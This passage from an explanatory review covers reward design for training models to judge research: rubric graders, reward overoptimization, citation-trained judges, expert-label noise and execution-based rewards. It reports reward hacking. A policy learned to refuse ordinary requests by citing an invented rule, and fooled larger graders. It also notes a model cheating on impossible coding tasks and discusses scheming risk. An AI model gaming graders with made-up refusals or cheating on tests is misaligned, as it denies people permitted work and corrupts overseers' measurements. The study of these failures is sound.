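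Goel and colleagues used a frozen copy of the model they were training, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, as the grader. It could grade plans better than it could write them because it was given the criteria and the reference solution, which the policy did not have. For each criterion, the grader checked the relevant part of the plan for seven general faults, such as vagueness, an overlooked flaw or wasted effort, and counted the criterion only if it found none. The reward was the share of criteria that counted, minus a penalty for exceeding a length limit. They added the limit because early policies wrote ever longer plans, which are more likely to touch on every criterion.

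Twenty-five machine learning experts then compared plans from the trained and untrained models for 100 goals. Three experts judged each pair of plans, and each had 45 minutes per comparison, for a total of 225 hours.

| What the experts compared | Share preferring the trained model |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Meeting the goal's requirements | 77.1% |
| Soundness of the investigation | 72.5% |
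| Likely research outcomes | 73.4% |
| Clarity about what to do | 43.7% |
| Feasibility without needless complexity | 36.4% |

The average usefulness score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. So training made the plans more thorough and probably better, but also somewhat harder to carry out.

All three experts agreed on 33 goals, and they preferred the trained model on 31 of them. Independent judgments would produce a similar result: if each expert had preferred the trained model 70% of the time, regardless of the goal, all three would have agreed on about 37 goals and preferred the trained model on about 34 of them. The average improvement is well supported, but there is little evidence that the experts agreed about which plans had improved. The researchers in *TASTE* also disagreed about individual proposals.

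In one published example from the study, the goal is to improve the documentation that language models read before using software tools. Half of the rubric's ten criteria repeat requirements in the goal, such as that the method must be fully automated. Others require a trial-and-error method modeled on how people learn to use tools, and a stopping rule based on comparing successive versions of the documentation. These look like features of the original paper's solution, so a good plan that solved the problem differently could lose marks. However, the experts rated 84% of the criteria they reviewed as at least necessary for a good plan.

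In a smaller experiment with Claude Sonnet 4 as the grader, a policy with 4 billion parameters went from meeting 12.0% of the criteria to 29.7%. The reference solutions, which Llama 4 Maverick wrote from the papers, met only 24.1%. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the vagueness of Llama's summaries. Still, a small model that had never run an experiment outscored summaries of successful research, so the score evidently depends a great deal on how thoroughly a plan is written up.

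The policy also seems to have learned general planning habits more than knowledge of a particular field. Training on medical goals raised its automated scores on machine learning goals by 15%. The medically trained policy also did better on the preprint goals than a policy trained on preprints. Such habits are useful, but a researcher can't use them to decide which of two sound experiments is more worth running.

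Goel and colleagues report relative gains of 12–22% in their abstract and 10–15% in their main results. Both ranges come from automated grading by three leading models. When they compared a similar panel's verdicts with the experts', agreement was only 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the 73.4% for research outcomes is a prediction by experts. The experts also did not compare the model's plans with plans by human researchers. The policy never had to choose a problem, because every goal came from a paper. Someone had already found each goal worth pursuing and had made enough progress to publish.

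### How far training can push a grader

Goel and colleagues used the policy from step 100 of training for their main results. After about step 120, the policy's own grader kept giving it higher scores, but Claude Sonnet 4's ratings no longer matched that trend. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, yet the policy's grader rated them as increasingly efficient, while Claude rated them as less so.

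This looks like overoptimization, in which the measured reward keeps rising while true quality falls. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in a simplified setting. Tracking true quality would have required a huge number of human ratings, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then trained policies on the smaller models' scores. The large model's score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

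For RL, they found that the true reward followed the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current policy and the starting one. The divergence is the average, over the current policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each output has become. A high *α* means the reward is a good guide early on, and a high *β* means its errors soon outweigh the gains. The starting policy has a true reward of zero by definition. The formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope approaches infinity.

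The slope of the curve is *α* − *β* − *β* log *d*. Setting it to zero gives the peak:

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta d^*$$

With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.5, for example, the true reward peaks at about 1.36 when *d* ≈ 2.72. The gain is gone by *d* ≈ 7.39, and further training makes the policy worse than it was at the start.

The curve has the same shape for any positive *α* and *β*. If *x* is the current distance divided by the distance at the peak, the share of the best possible gain is

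$$\frac{R(d)}{R(d^*)} = x\,(1-\log x)$$

At half the ideal distance, the policy has 85% of the best gain. At twice the ideal distance it has 61%, and at about 2.7 times it has none. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty for drifting, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so *d* grows roughly in proportion to the steps. Stopping too early therefore loses less of the gain than stopping too late by the same factor. The reward used in training doesn't show when the policy has passed the peak, so the developer needs some other measure of quality to find it.

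Better graders allow more training before the true reward peaks. In these experiments, larger reward models had a lower *β*, while *α* stayed about the same. If *β* falls from 0.5 to 0.4 in the example, the peak moves from 2.72 to 4.48 and the best true reward rises by about a third. But as long as *β* is positive, the true reward still has a peak, and more computing power can't raise it above that peak unless the grader changes.

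Simple random error wouldn't produce this decline. If a grader's score were true quality plus independent noise, and both followed bell curves with equal variance, choosing outputs with higher scores would still improve true quality, by half as much as the scores suggest. Gao and colleagues conclude that the cause must be either noise that doesn't fit these assumptions or errors that optimization exploits, and the experiments by Egashira and colleagues showed the latter.

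They also tried a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. This had much the same effect as stopping early and didn't raise true quality at a given distance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but peaked at nearly the same distance. That is mildly reassuring about larger policies, though the comparison covers only two sizes of a 2020 model family.

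In experiments with ordinary requests, Gao and colleagues found that a reward model trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance. Experts in the study of research plans spent 45 minutes on each comparison, so 2,000 would take them 1,500 hours. Research plans might need more or fewer comparisons than ordinary requests.

Later work supports the general pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that, with GPT-4 as the measure of quality, the same formula fits methods that train a policy directly on preferences without a separate reward model. But *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of preference data. Developers therefore can't use their formula to predict how much further they could safely optimize a policy after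 collecting another 1,000 expert ratings.

### Keeping the reward informative

A fixed rubric also becomes less informative as the policy improves, because a criterion that every output in a group meets gives GRPO no training signal. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced criteria that every current output fully satisfied. A stronger model compared the outputs and wrote new criteria for differences in quality that the rest of the rubric missed.

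They tested this on writing video scripts. The average score on 12 fixed measures was 71.98 with a fixed rubric for each request and 75.80 when criteria were replaced. New criteria about flaws in the current scripts worked better than criteria about desirable qualities, which reached 73.96. Two other methods of changing the rubric did worse than the corresponding fixed rubrics, so changing the rubric isn't enough by itself. GPT-5.4 both wrote the new criteria and graded the final scripts, which could inflate the gain, but blind comparisons by people also favored the method.

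*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) made two changes. First, the grader compared outputs in pairs, because a grader that would give eight stories the same mark may still be able to pick the better of two. Each story's reward on a criterion is the share of the other stories that it beats. Second, training added a new criterion every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight and the earlier ones split the rest equally, so with five criteria the newest has a weight of 1/2 and the others have 1/8 each. This schedule shifts weight to a new criterion by the time the policy starts to exploit an earlier one.

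The grader was a frozen copy of the starting model, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. On a benchmark of short fiction, the trained policy beat the starting model in 73.9% of comparisons, against 57.5% for a policy trained with ordinary rubric rewards. The ordinary method leveled off within a few hundred steps, while the new one kept improving past 1,000 and preserved more variety in the outputs. But on another writing benchmark, the two methods were nearly equal, at 80.9 and 80.3.

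GPT-5.2 graded the fiction benchmark, but Motwani and colleagues also asked people, who preferred the trained policy's stories 70.5% of the time. On HealthBench, they report that the trained policy improved on the starting model by 14.6% on the full set and by 25.4% on a subset where physicians agreed on the criteria. These results support the idea that a model can recognize work that is better than what it usually produces, at least for stories and health advice.

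Pairwise grading takes more compute than scoring each output separately, because comparing every pair in a group of eight outputs requires 28 comparisons rather than eight scores. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that pairwise grading made training take about six times as long on the same hardware.

*RLAC* (2025) offers a different fix for rubrics that deduct only a few points for a fatal flaw. It counts an output as correct only if the output meets every criterion. Checking every criterion would be slow, so a second model, the critic, names the one that the output is most likely to violate, and an external validator checks only that one. The critic earns a reward if it is right, and the policy earns the reward otherwise. Both models keep learning, so the critic has to find new faults as the policy fixes old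 ones.

On short biographies, the critic method raised the share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9%. Checking every fact gave 86.7% but needed 5.7 times as many checks, and a fixed reward model reached only 72.3%. The gains on code were much smaller. The critic method raised a model's average across several benchmarks from 55.1 to 56.6, compared with 55.9 for training on complete test suites, while running 97.5% fewer tests.

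The critic has to keep learning. When *RLAC* froze it in the coding experiment, the share of its proposed tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds. The method also depends entirely on the validator. When the validator gave random verdicts, a smaller biography model ended up slightly less accurate than before training.

A critic of the ablation study might object that three runs can't detect such a small effect, and a program could confirm this. If the critic objected instead that the team would keep the whole filter anyway, the validator would need evidence of what the team would do.

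### Graders that reason, and policies that fool them

A stronger grader would reduce the need for such arrangements. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) proposes one that writes out its reasoning before giving a score. The method first trains the grader with RL on synthetic judgments, then uses the grader's scores to train the policy. It works best when the grader is trained on outputs from the policy it will score.

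Liu and colleagues tested whether reasoning makes a grader safe to train against. Like Gao and colleagues, they treated a stronger model's marks as correct. Their stronger model was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and they trained a series of Qwen models to reproduce its marks from 0 to 9. Some of these graders gave a mark immediately, and others learned to imitate the stronger model's reasoning first.

Policies trained with the graders that didn't reason showed the familiar overoptimization. They came to earn nearly perfect marks from those graders while their marks from gpt-oss-120b fell. Using a larger grader only delayed the decline, and adding rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b didn't prevent it. With the reasoning graders, marks from the grader and from gpt-oss-120b rose together, so those marks alone showed no sign of overoptimization.

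Liu and colleagues then read the outputs and found that their most successful policy, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, had learned to refuse ordinary requests. In the 100 examples they inspected, it consistently cited an invented rule, then added text endorsing the refusal. Warning gpt-oss-120b about the trick in its instructions didn't fix the problem.

The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. On the creative writing part of a popular benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Two Qwen policies with the same training scored much lower, so the result partly depends on the starting model. Newer graders may well detect this trick, but it is still worrying that a small policy learned by trial and error to fool much larger models.

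Ordinary tests of the graders would not have predicted the outcome either. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b, a 14-billion-parameter grader with rubrics but no reasoning scored 89.7, and an 8-billion-parameter reasoning grader scored 89.3. Yet gpt-oss-120b rated the policies trained against the first grader poorly and those trained against the second highly.

The policies trained with reasoning graders improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, apparently once they learned the trick. A score that keeps rising past 1,000 steps can therefore mean either that training is working or that the policy has learned a similar trick. For *Rubric Curriculum RL*, the human comparisons are better evidence than the long rise in score.

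A developer can respond by continuing to change the criteria, as Motwani and colleagues did, or by using an external validator where one exists. A developer can also monitor a separate grader and stop training when its scores disagree with the training grader's, which is how Goel and colleagues chose step 100. This catches errors that only the training grader makes, but GPT-4.1, which was also a separate grader, misjudged the same outputs.

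The most direct response is to train the grader on the policy's latest outputs, as *Reasoning over mathematical objects* recommends. Liu and colleagues had trained their graders on outputs from other models, so the training data included none of the policy's exploits. But new training examples need correct labels, and gpt-oss-120b would have labeled the refusals as excellent. Anyone who read a few refusals could have labeled them correctly in seconds. A research plan full of impressive but useless controls is much harder to label, and even experts given 45 minutes per comparison often disagreed.

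## Learning from citations and expert preferences

Researchers judge one another's work mostly by choosing what to build on and cite. These judgments already exist for millions of papers, so a developer can train a model on them without paying experts to read anything. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, call this reinforcement learning from community feedback. They used citation counts to build pairs of papers, trained a judge model to predict which paper in each pair was cited more, and used its judgments as the reward for a policy that proposes research ideas.

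### Turning citations into a reward

Tong and colleagues started with 2.1 million papers posted to the preprint server arXiv through 2024. They paired only papers from the same subcategory and a similar period, because citation counts depend heavily on a paper's age and the size of its field. They kept a pair if one paper had at least eight more citations than the other and the gap was at least 30% of the higher count. Papers with 20 and 12 citations would qualify, but papers with 100 and 75 wouldn't. This gave 720,341 pairs, of which 83% came from physics and only about 10% from computer science.

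The judge is a language model that receives the titles, abstracts and publication dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning, and predicts which paper has more citations. Tong and colleagues trained it with GRPO, using eight attempts per pair and a reward of 1 for a correct answer. This stage is ordinary RLVR in which citation counts determine which answer is correct.

In the last stage, they gave a second model, the policy, the title and abstract of each of 4,000 highly cited papers from 2025. For each paper, the policy proposed eight follow-up ideas, also written as titles and abstracts. The judge compared the ideas in pairs, and each idea's reward was its share of wins, as in *Rubric Curriculum RL*.

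### How well the judge predicts citations

Tong and colleagues tested each pair twice, with the papers in both orders, and counted an answer only if the judge was right both times. Random guessing would therefore score about 25%, not 50%. The smallest model scored 5.3% before training, probably because it kept naming the same position, so some of the dramatic gains among small models come from learning to ignore the order. The largest Qwen3 judge, with 30 billion parameters, is more informative:

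| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out papers from the same fields | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers published in 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Physics, after training only on computer science | 64.4% | 70.9% |
| Biology preprints | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Peer-review scores at ICLR | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

Accuracy on pairs published after the base model's release still rose from 69.6% to 81.4%, so memory alone doesn't explain the result for later papers. Transfer between fields is weaker. A judge trained on all fields reached 81.2% in physics, more than ten points above the one trained only on computer science. The gain in biology amounts to nine pairs out of 160 and may be chance.

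GPT-5.4, a strong general model with no special training for this task, scored 81.6% on the held-out papers, within sampling error of the trained judge. The training mostly brought a small, cheap model up to that level, which is useful because computing the reward takes 28 comparisons per group.

The tests also contain easier pairs than the training data. In each held-out pair, one paper had at least twice as many citations as the other and at least 32 more. For the ICLR test, Tong and colleagues dropped the half of the papers with the least confident reviewers and the half whose reviewers disagreed most, then kept only the top and bottom tenth by rating. The median gap between paired papers was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. The judge can evidently tell a paper that reviewers loved from one they agreed to reject, but most decisions about what to work on are between more closely matched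 options.

### From citations to judgment

Suppose the judge predicted citations perfectly. How often would it pick the better paper? That depends on how much of the difference in citations comes from quality and how much from topic, reputation and luck. If quality accounts for a share *s* of the variation between matched papers, and all the influences are independent and follow bell curves, the answer for a random pair is

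$$P(\text{picks the better paper}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\sqrt{s}}{\pi}$$

The perfect forecaster picks the better paper 75% of the time when *s* is one half and 67% of the time when *s* is one quarter. Nobody has measured *s*, partly because there is no agreed measure of quality to compare citations with.

The judges probably don't rely only on famous authors or broad topics. Tong and colleagues built 541 pairs of papers from the same computer science professor, quarter and subcategories, and another 245 pairs with closely related topics, as measured by text similarity. Training still improved both Qwen3 judges by 8.3 to 11.8 points on these pairs. The judges also aren't given authors' names, so reputation can help them only if they recognize a paper or its style.

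Fashion is harder to control for, because two papers can have similar topics while only one concerns a method that is about to be widely adopted. In one published example, the judge correctly picks a paper on a new RL algorithm over one on synthetic training data. The stated reasons include the topic, "citation momentum" and the tendency of optimization algorithms to stay relevant. These are good reasons to expect citations, but they have little to do with whether the work is sound. The controls also don't account for the type of paper, and a survey or a software library can collect citations without containing an important idea.

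Another gap, which matters more for choosing experiments, is that the judge learned from finished papers, whose abstracts usually report results, while a proposal has no results yet. If a paper's method really does halve the cost of training, that is a good reason to expect citations. But a judge that has learned to favor strong results may simply favor proposals that promise them.

Citations also arrive slowly. Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as the total citations it is ever expected to get, but they counted citations for the 2025 papers in July 2026, roughly seven to nineteen months after publication. They acknowledge that some important papers attract few citations at first. A developer could wait ten years for better labels, but would then be training the judge on outdated priorities.

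### Scoring ideas by the same standard

Tong and colleagues had three strong language models vote on whether the trained or the untrained policy had proposed the better follow-up to each of 200 papers. The trained 30-billion-parameter policy won 81.5% of the time, and 83.0% on papers published after its training examples. Training also raised the policy's average win rate against the three models' own ideas from 30.3% to 54.2%.

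The voters received the same instructions as the judge that supplied the reward, which were to say which "paper" would have more citations. So the evaluation shows that the policy learned to meet this standard as other models judge it. Tong and colleagues defend the vote by noting that it picks the more cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time. But nobody had optimized those papers to score well with a language model, and Liu and colleagues showed that a policy trained against one grader can fool another.

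A comparison in the study suggests that citations contributed only part of the gain. When Tong and colleagues used an untrained 4-billion-parameter model as the judge, the resulting policy beat its starting point 73.0% of the time. An even contest would be 50%, so 23 of the 31.5 points above that level came without any training on citations. Perhaps any reasonable judge improves a policy's ideas, or perhaps judges reward abstracts that sound more ambitious, since the reward included no check on whether the promised results were plausible. Distinguishing these explanations would require carrying out the ideas, and Tong and colleagues list the lack of such experiments as a limitation.

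### Learning one researcher's taste

Citations combine the preferences of thousands of people, whereas *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate reward model for each researcher. Gu and colleagues collected 400 real requests for research ideas and had five language models produce 2,000 ideas, five per request. Two PhD researchers rated every idea from −2 to 2. Three language models, which Gu and colleagues also call researchers, scored the same ideas on seven scales.

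The reward models learned from 320 of the requests. On the other 80, Gu and colleagues measured how often each reward model put two ideas in the order its target researcher preferred, leaving out ties:

| Reward model trained on ratings by | Agreement with PhD 1 | Agreement with PhD 2 |
|---|---|---|
| PhD 1 | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| PhD 2 | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.5% | 53.0% |
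| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 45.8% |

These figures are slightly inflated, because Gu and colleagues also used the 80 requests to decide which version of each reward model to keep. For PhD 1, a model of PhD 2's taste was almost as good as a model of PhD 1's own. The models trained on language models' ratings did much worse, but they also received a literature review that the others didn't, so the ratings may not explain the whole gap. The result is still a reason to doubt that votes by language models can replace human judges of research ideas.

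The two people seem to have agreed with each other far more than the experts in *TASTE*, who hardly agreed at all about competing answers to the same question. This may be because the candidates in *TIGER* came from models ranging from the small Qwen3-8B to GPT-5.6 Sol, so many pairs probably contained one plainly weaker idea, while all the proposals in *TASTE* came from one model. During RL, the eight ideas in a group also come from one model, so the reward model has to make the harder kind of comparison.

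Gu and colleagues then trained a Qwen3-8B policy for each researcher. Another model rewrote each idea in neutral language before it was scored, so that persuasive wording wouldn't earn a higher reward. A separate quality judge deducted points for misrepresented literature, lack of novelty, infeasible plans, low significance and incoherence.

In blind comparisons with ideas from GPT-4.1, a much larger but old model, PhD 1 preferred the personal policy's idea in 19 of 30 pairs and PhD 2 in 17 of 30. Choosing at random would give a result at least as high as PhD 1's about 10% of the time and PhD 2's about 29% of the time. The language models also chose their own policies' ideas over GPT-4.1's, in 57% to 68% of 76 pairs, and over ideas from one another's policies. Gu and colleagues didn't run that last test with the two PhDs, so it isn't known whether PhD 1 would prefer ideas from their own policy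 to ideas from PhD 2's.

With GPT-5.6 Terra as the target and the judge, both the taste reward and the quality judge improved the policy, but the quality judge mattered more. The full policy beat one trained without the taste reward in 51 of 76 comparisons, and one trained without the quality judge in 69 of 76. The quality judge probably mattered more because the policy exploited the taste model when nothing else restrained it.

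### How many expert labels are enough

Expert preferences avoid some problems with citations. Experts can judge an idea within an hour, even if nobody has tried it, and they can ignore fashion. But they are expensive and often disagree.

The cost of disagreement is easy to estimate if its only cause is random error. Suppose each expert picks the better of two proposals with probability *a*. The average label then leans toward the right answer by 2*a* − 1 and, as with noisy experiments, halving that lean roughly quadruples the number of labels needed. The rate at which two independent experts agree is again *A* = *a*² + (1 − *a*)², which gives

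$$\frac{\text{noisy labels needed}}{\text{error-free labels needed}} \approx \frac{1}{(2a-1)^2} = \frac{1}{2A-1}$$

In *TASTE*, experts agreed 53% of the time on proposals answering the same question. At that rate, a developer needs about 17 times as many labels as with error-free experts. If research proposals required 2,000 error-free labels, roughly the minimum that Gao and colleagues found for ordinary requests, real experts would have to supply about 33,000. At 45 minutes each, that is 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work for one person. The true requirement could be far higher because 53% is so close to the 50% expected by chance, and if the experts really agree no more often than chance, no number of labels is enough.

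Filtering out the less confident judgments would make the training set smaller and cleaner but save very little expert time. Agreement among confident judgments was 68% after discussion, which lowers the multiplier to about 2.8, so the developer would need only 5,600 labels. But fewer than a fifth of the judgments were that confident, so the experts would still have to make and discuss at least 28,000 of them.

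Dropping disagreements also changes what the reward model learns. Nothing is lost if the experts disagreed because somebody misread a proposal, but dropping disagreements about whether a new technique would generalize removes the kind of question that research judgment is supposed to answer. Unusual ideas are especially likely to be dropped, because experts are likely to disagree about them. And a reward model trained only on clear cases will have to extrapolate once the policy produces eight proposals of similar quality.

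Some ways of collecting preferences take less expert effort. Rating five ideas gives up to ten pairs, so the 2,000 ratings from each researcher in *TIGER* yield up to 4,000 comparisons. Training on one person's ratings also avoids treating researchers' different priorities as errors, though it makes that person's blind spots part of the reward. Experts may be more useful for checking a policy than for training it. Goel and colleagues needed only 300 judgments to establish that people preferred their trained planner on average.

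### Questions with no eventual answer

Papers eventually gather citations, and researchers can run proposed experiments, but some questions never get even that much feedback. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) call a question conceptual if it has no accessible correct answer and no accepted method for settling it, but people can make progress on it by debating arguments. Many questions in philosophy fit this definition, as do some about the strategy for making future AI systems safe.

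Their solution is to rate arguments instead of conclusions. People who disagree about a moral theory can still agree that a particular objection misses the point. One argument in the dataset is meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated this critique between 0 and 0.05 out of 1, because reporting a moral belief isn't making a moral claim. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. Another critique is that the hidden "ought" is in the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The experts gave that critique 0.95 or higher.

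The original dataset has 951 critiques of 442 positions. Raters scored each critique overall and on features such as how central its target was and how successfully it attacked that target. Rating a short critique took 5 to 15 minutes. In a test on 52 critiques, several raters worked separately, then spent seven or eight hours discussing their differences. They were told to change a rating only in response to a specific point, not because others disagreed. Only three large disagreements remained. On the critiques that everyone rated, the raters' final scores differed from the group average by 0.044 to 0.065 on a combined error measure. The best model at the time, GPT-5, was off by 0.153.

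Discussion therefore worked much better here than in *TASTE*, perhaps because many disputes were about what a text meant, which rereading can settle. In one case, raters agreed on how strong a critique was while disagreeing about whether its conclusion was right. But the raters were a small group with shared interests, and each rater's error was measured against an average that included their own score. The dataset, which has since grown to 1,461 arguments, also depends heavily on one of these raters, Emery Cooper, who rated nearly all of them, according to Anthropic. Epoch AI counts 2,140 expert ratings, so a large share of the arguments must have only one.

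Cooper and colleagues found that letting models reason at length usually didn't make them better at rating critiques. Their best guess was that the models' reasoning had been trained on math and code and didn't carry over to conceptual questions. Reasoning did help a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, in a small evaluation in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, reducing its ranking error from 0.065 to 0.050. The evaluation doesn't show whether this improvement came from training on math and code or from other training.

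The same project trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate the experts' ratings, which closed about half of the gap between it and Opus 4.8. Each training run used only a few hundred critiques, far fewer than the estimate for research proposals. So few could be enough because these labels are less noisy and the model may already have had much of the skill. Most of the improvement came from recognizing bad critiques. Before training, the model gave a score of 0.9 or higher to 29% of the worst critiques written by language models. Afterwards, it scored none of them that high. The improvement persisted when the critiques were reworded, so the model hadn't merely learned to distrust a certain style. Nobody has yet used this judge as a reward, and its developers expect reward hacking to be a major problem.

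### Approval without correctness

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that human approval is the wrong reward for some alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. Their concern is that human judgment can be systematically wrong, and averaging more opinions doesn't remove an error that everybody shares. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted that light traveled through an invisible "aether" until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. The paper's authors accept that human judgment can be reliable even without a clear criterion, since people recognize a bus in a picture without being able to define exactly what makes the picture show one.

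Training on approval would then make the remaining errors harder to find. Suppose 90 flawed reports contain an obvious mistake, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and ten contain a subtle one, which they catch 10% of the time. Reviewers would approve nine reports of each kind, so the share of flawed reports with subtle mistakes would rise from a tenth before review to half among those approved, and RL reinforces whatever reviewers approve. Bowkis and colleagues add that AI systems may make mistakes unlike the ones reviewers know from human work, and may produce more research than anyone can check carefully.

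Even sound studies can add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose ten studies each double the odds that a new system is not "scheming", meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Starting from even odds, ten independent studies would reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on one assumption about how models work, and there is still a 10% chance that it's false and the studies are worthless, the probability is about 5%, roughly 50 times as high. AI systems that do research are especially likely to share assumptions if they have the same weights and training data. In most sciences, later work would expose the mistake, but here the first clear sign might be a dangerous system that is already deployed.

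The usual reply, which Amodei also gave Patel, is that models will generalize beyond tasks that a program can check. Models already write well, for example, although no program can check good writing. Bowkis and colleagues respond that people can judge writing fairly reliably, so this example isn't evidence about tasks that they can't. They see more promise in training on a related task that people can check, but someone still has to show that the skill carries over to the original task. Another approach is to split a hard judgment into easier ones. The ratings by Cooper and colleagues are some evidence that this can work, at least for short arguments. But the ratings don't show how to combine the easier judgments, and the raters could agree and still be wrong.

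The argument by Bowkis and colleagues is stronger as a warning than as a prediction, because people noticed many of the failures it cites in current models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat on 45% of a set of impossible coding tasks. Bowkis and colleagues concede that such errors are often easy to catch today. Few direct replies have appeared so far. Chen and colleagues, whose agents beat human proposals at fixing known failures, cite the argument and accept that their results may not extend to open-ended, hard-to-supervise research.

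Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying the problem with finished projects whose results were published after a model's training cutoff. Researchers could give agents the notes and code from partway through a project, have them continue, and compare their conclusions with what the original team found. They could also have nonexperts supervise work that experts can check. Since the conclusions can be checked in both tests, they can show whether a way of supervising research leads to correct conclusions or only to agreement.

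## Rewarding ideas by running the experiment

A grader that only reads a proposal has to predict what would happen if someone tried it. A developer can instead have a program implement the proposal, run the experiment and use the measured result as an execution reward, which a policy can't earn with impressive prose alone.

### Ideas that looked better on paper

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, measured how far reviewers go wrong when they judge ideas by reading them. The ideas, all for new ways of prompting language models, came from an earlier study. Human experts had written some, and an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the rest. Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an unlabeled idea within their preferred topics. Nineteen received a human expert's idea and 24 the agent's.

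The researchers had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper, and they spent an average of 103 hours. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Then 58 expert reviewers scored the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from. The table compares these scores with the ones the ideas had received before anybody tried them, on a scale from 1 to 10:

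| Score | Human ideas, before → after | Model's ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

The model's ideas fell significantly more than the human ideas on all four scores. They also ended up lower on all four, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance. A test that treats all 181 reviews as independent finds significant differences on most scores, but several reviews of the same project aren't independent evidence about AI ideas. The study therefore shows that the model's lead disappeared, but leaves open whether the human ideas were better.

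Before execution, reviewers often scored a method on the assumption that it would work. Afterwards, they could see weak results, missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. Changes to the plans explain little of the drop in scores, since ideas in both groups needed about three changes each. In six of the model's projects, the researchers used automatic scoring instead of the planned human ratings, but excluding those six didn't change the conclusion.

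An idea's score before execution only weakly predicted its score afterwards on most measures, and for excitement about the model's ideas the correlation was moderately negative. Rewarding a policy for how much its ideas excited reviewers before execution would, if anything, have trained it to produce ideas that were rated less exciting afterwards. The model is old and the ideas were all about prompting, so the gap between scores before and after execution may be different today.

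### An automatic laboratory

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, replaced the human researchers with an automatic system. It tests an idea in four steps:

1. A language model, called the ideator, describes a change to an existing training program in ordinary prose.
2. The implementer asks a coding model for ten versions of the code in parallel. If a version can't be merged into the existing program, the coding model sees the error and gets up to two chances to revise it. The first version that merges goes forward.
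3. The scheduler checks what hardware the experiment needs and waits until it is free.
4. The worker runs the experiment and uploads the result. If the code crashes, the idea has no result.

Si and colleagues built two research environments. In the pretraining environment, the ideator tries to improve a program that trains a small language model with 124 million parameters. Each run lasts 25 minutes, and the reward is 1 divided by the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. In the post-training environment, the ideator tries to improve the GRPO algorithm used to train a math model with 1.5 billion parameters. The score is the highest accuracy the model reaches on validation problems within a fixed time.

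Several times during development, an idea changed the model so that it could see the tokens it was supposed to predict. To protect the pretraining score from this, Si and colleagues added a final test that makes the model predict one token at a time.

The measured result also depends on which model writes the code. In the post-training environment, 84% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas produced a valid result when Sonnet implemented them, but only 42% did when GPT-5 implemented them.

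Si and colleagues first tried evolutionary search, which doesn't change the ideator's weights. In each round, the ideator writes some variations on earlier ideas that beat the baseline and some new ideas that differ from what it has tried. The balance starts at half and half and shifts toward variations. After ten rounds of 50 or 80 ideas, the best results were:

| | Math accuracy | Time to reach the target loss in pretraining |
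|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Best idea from search | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best human entry | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

These are large improvements over the starting programs. But the human record for pretraining, from a public speed contest, was still more than nine times as fast. In math, the search narrowly beat the human entry, which was the best solution in a Stanford class. The published accuracies all differ by multiples of 0.2 points, which suggests 500 validation problems. If so, the search won by three problems.

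Sonnet achieved the math result by finding that a basic form of RL, without GRPO's clipping, worked better in this setup, and then tuning the settings around it. It reached its best score in the second round. GPT-5 also leveled off early, while Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving in both environments.

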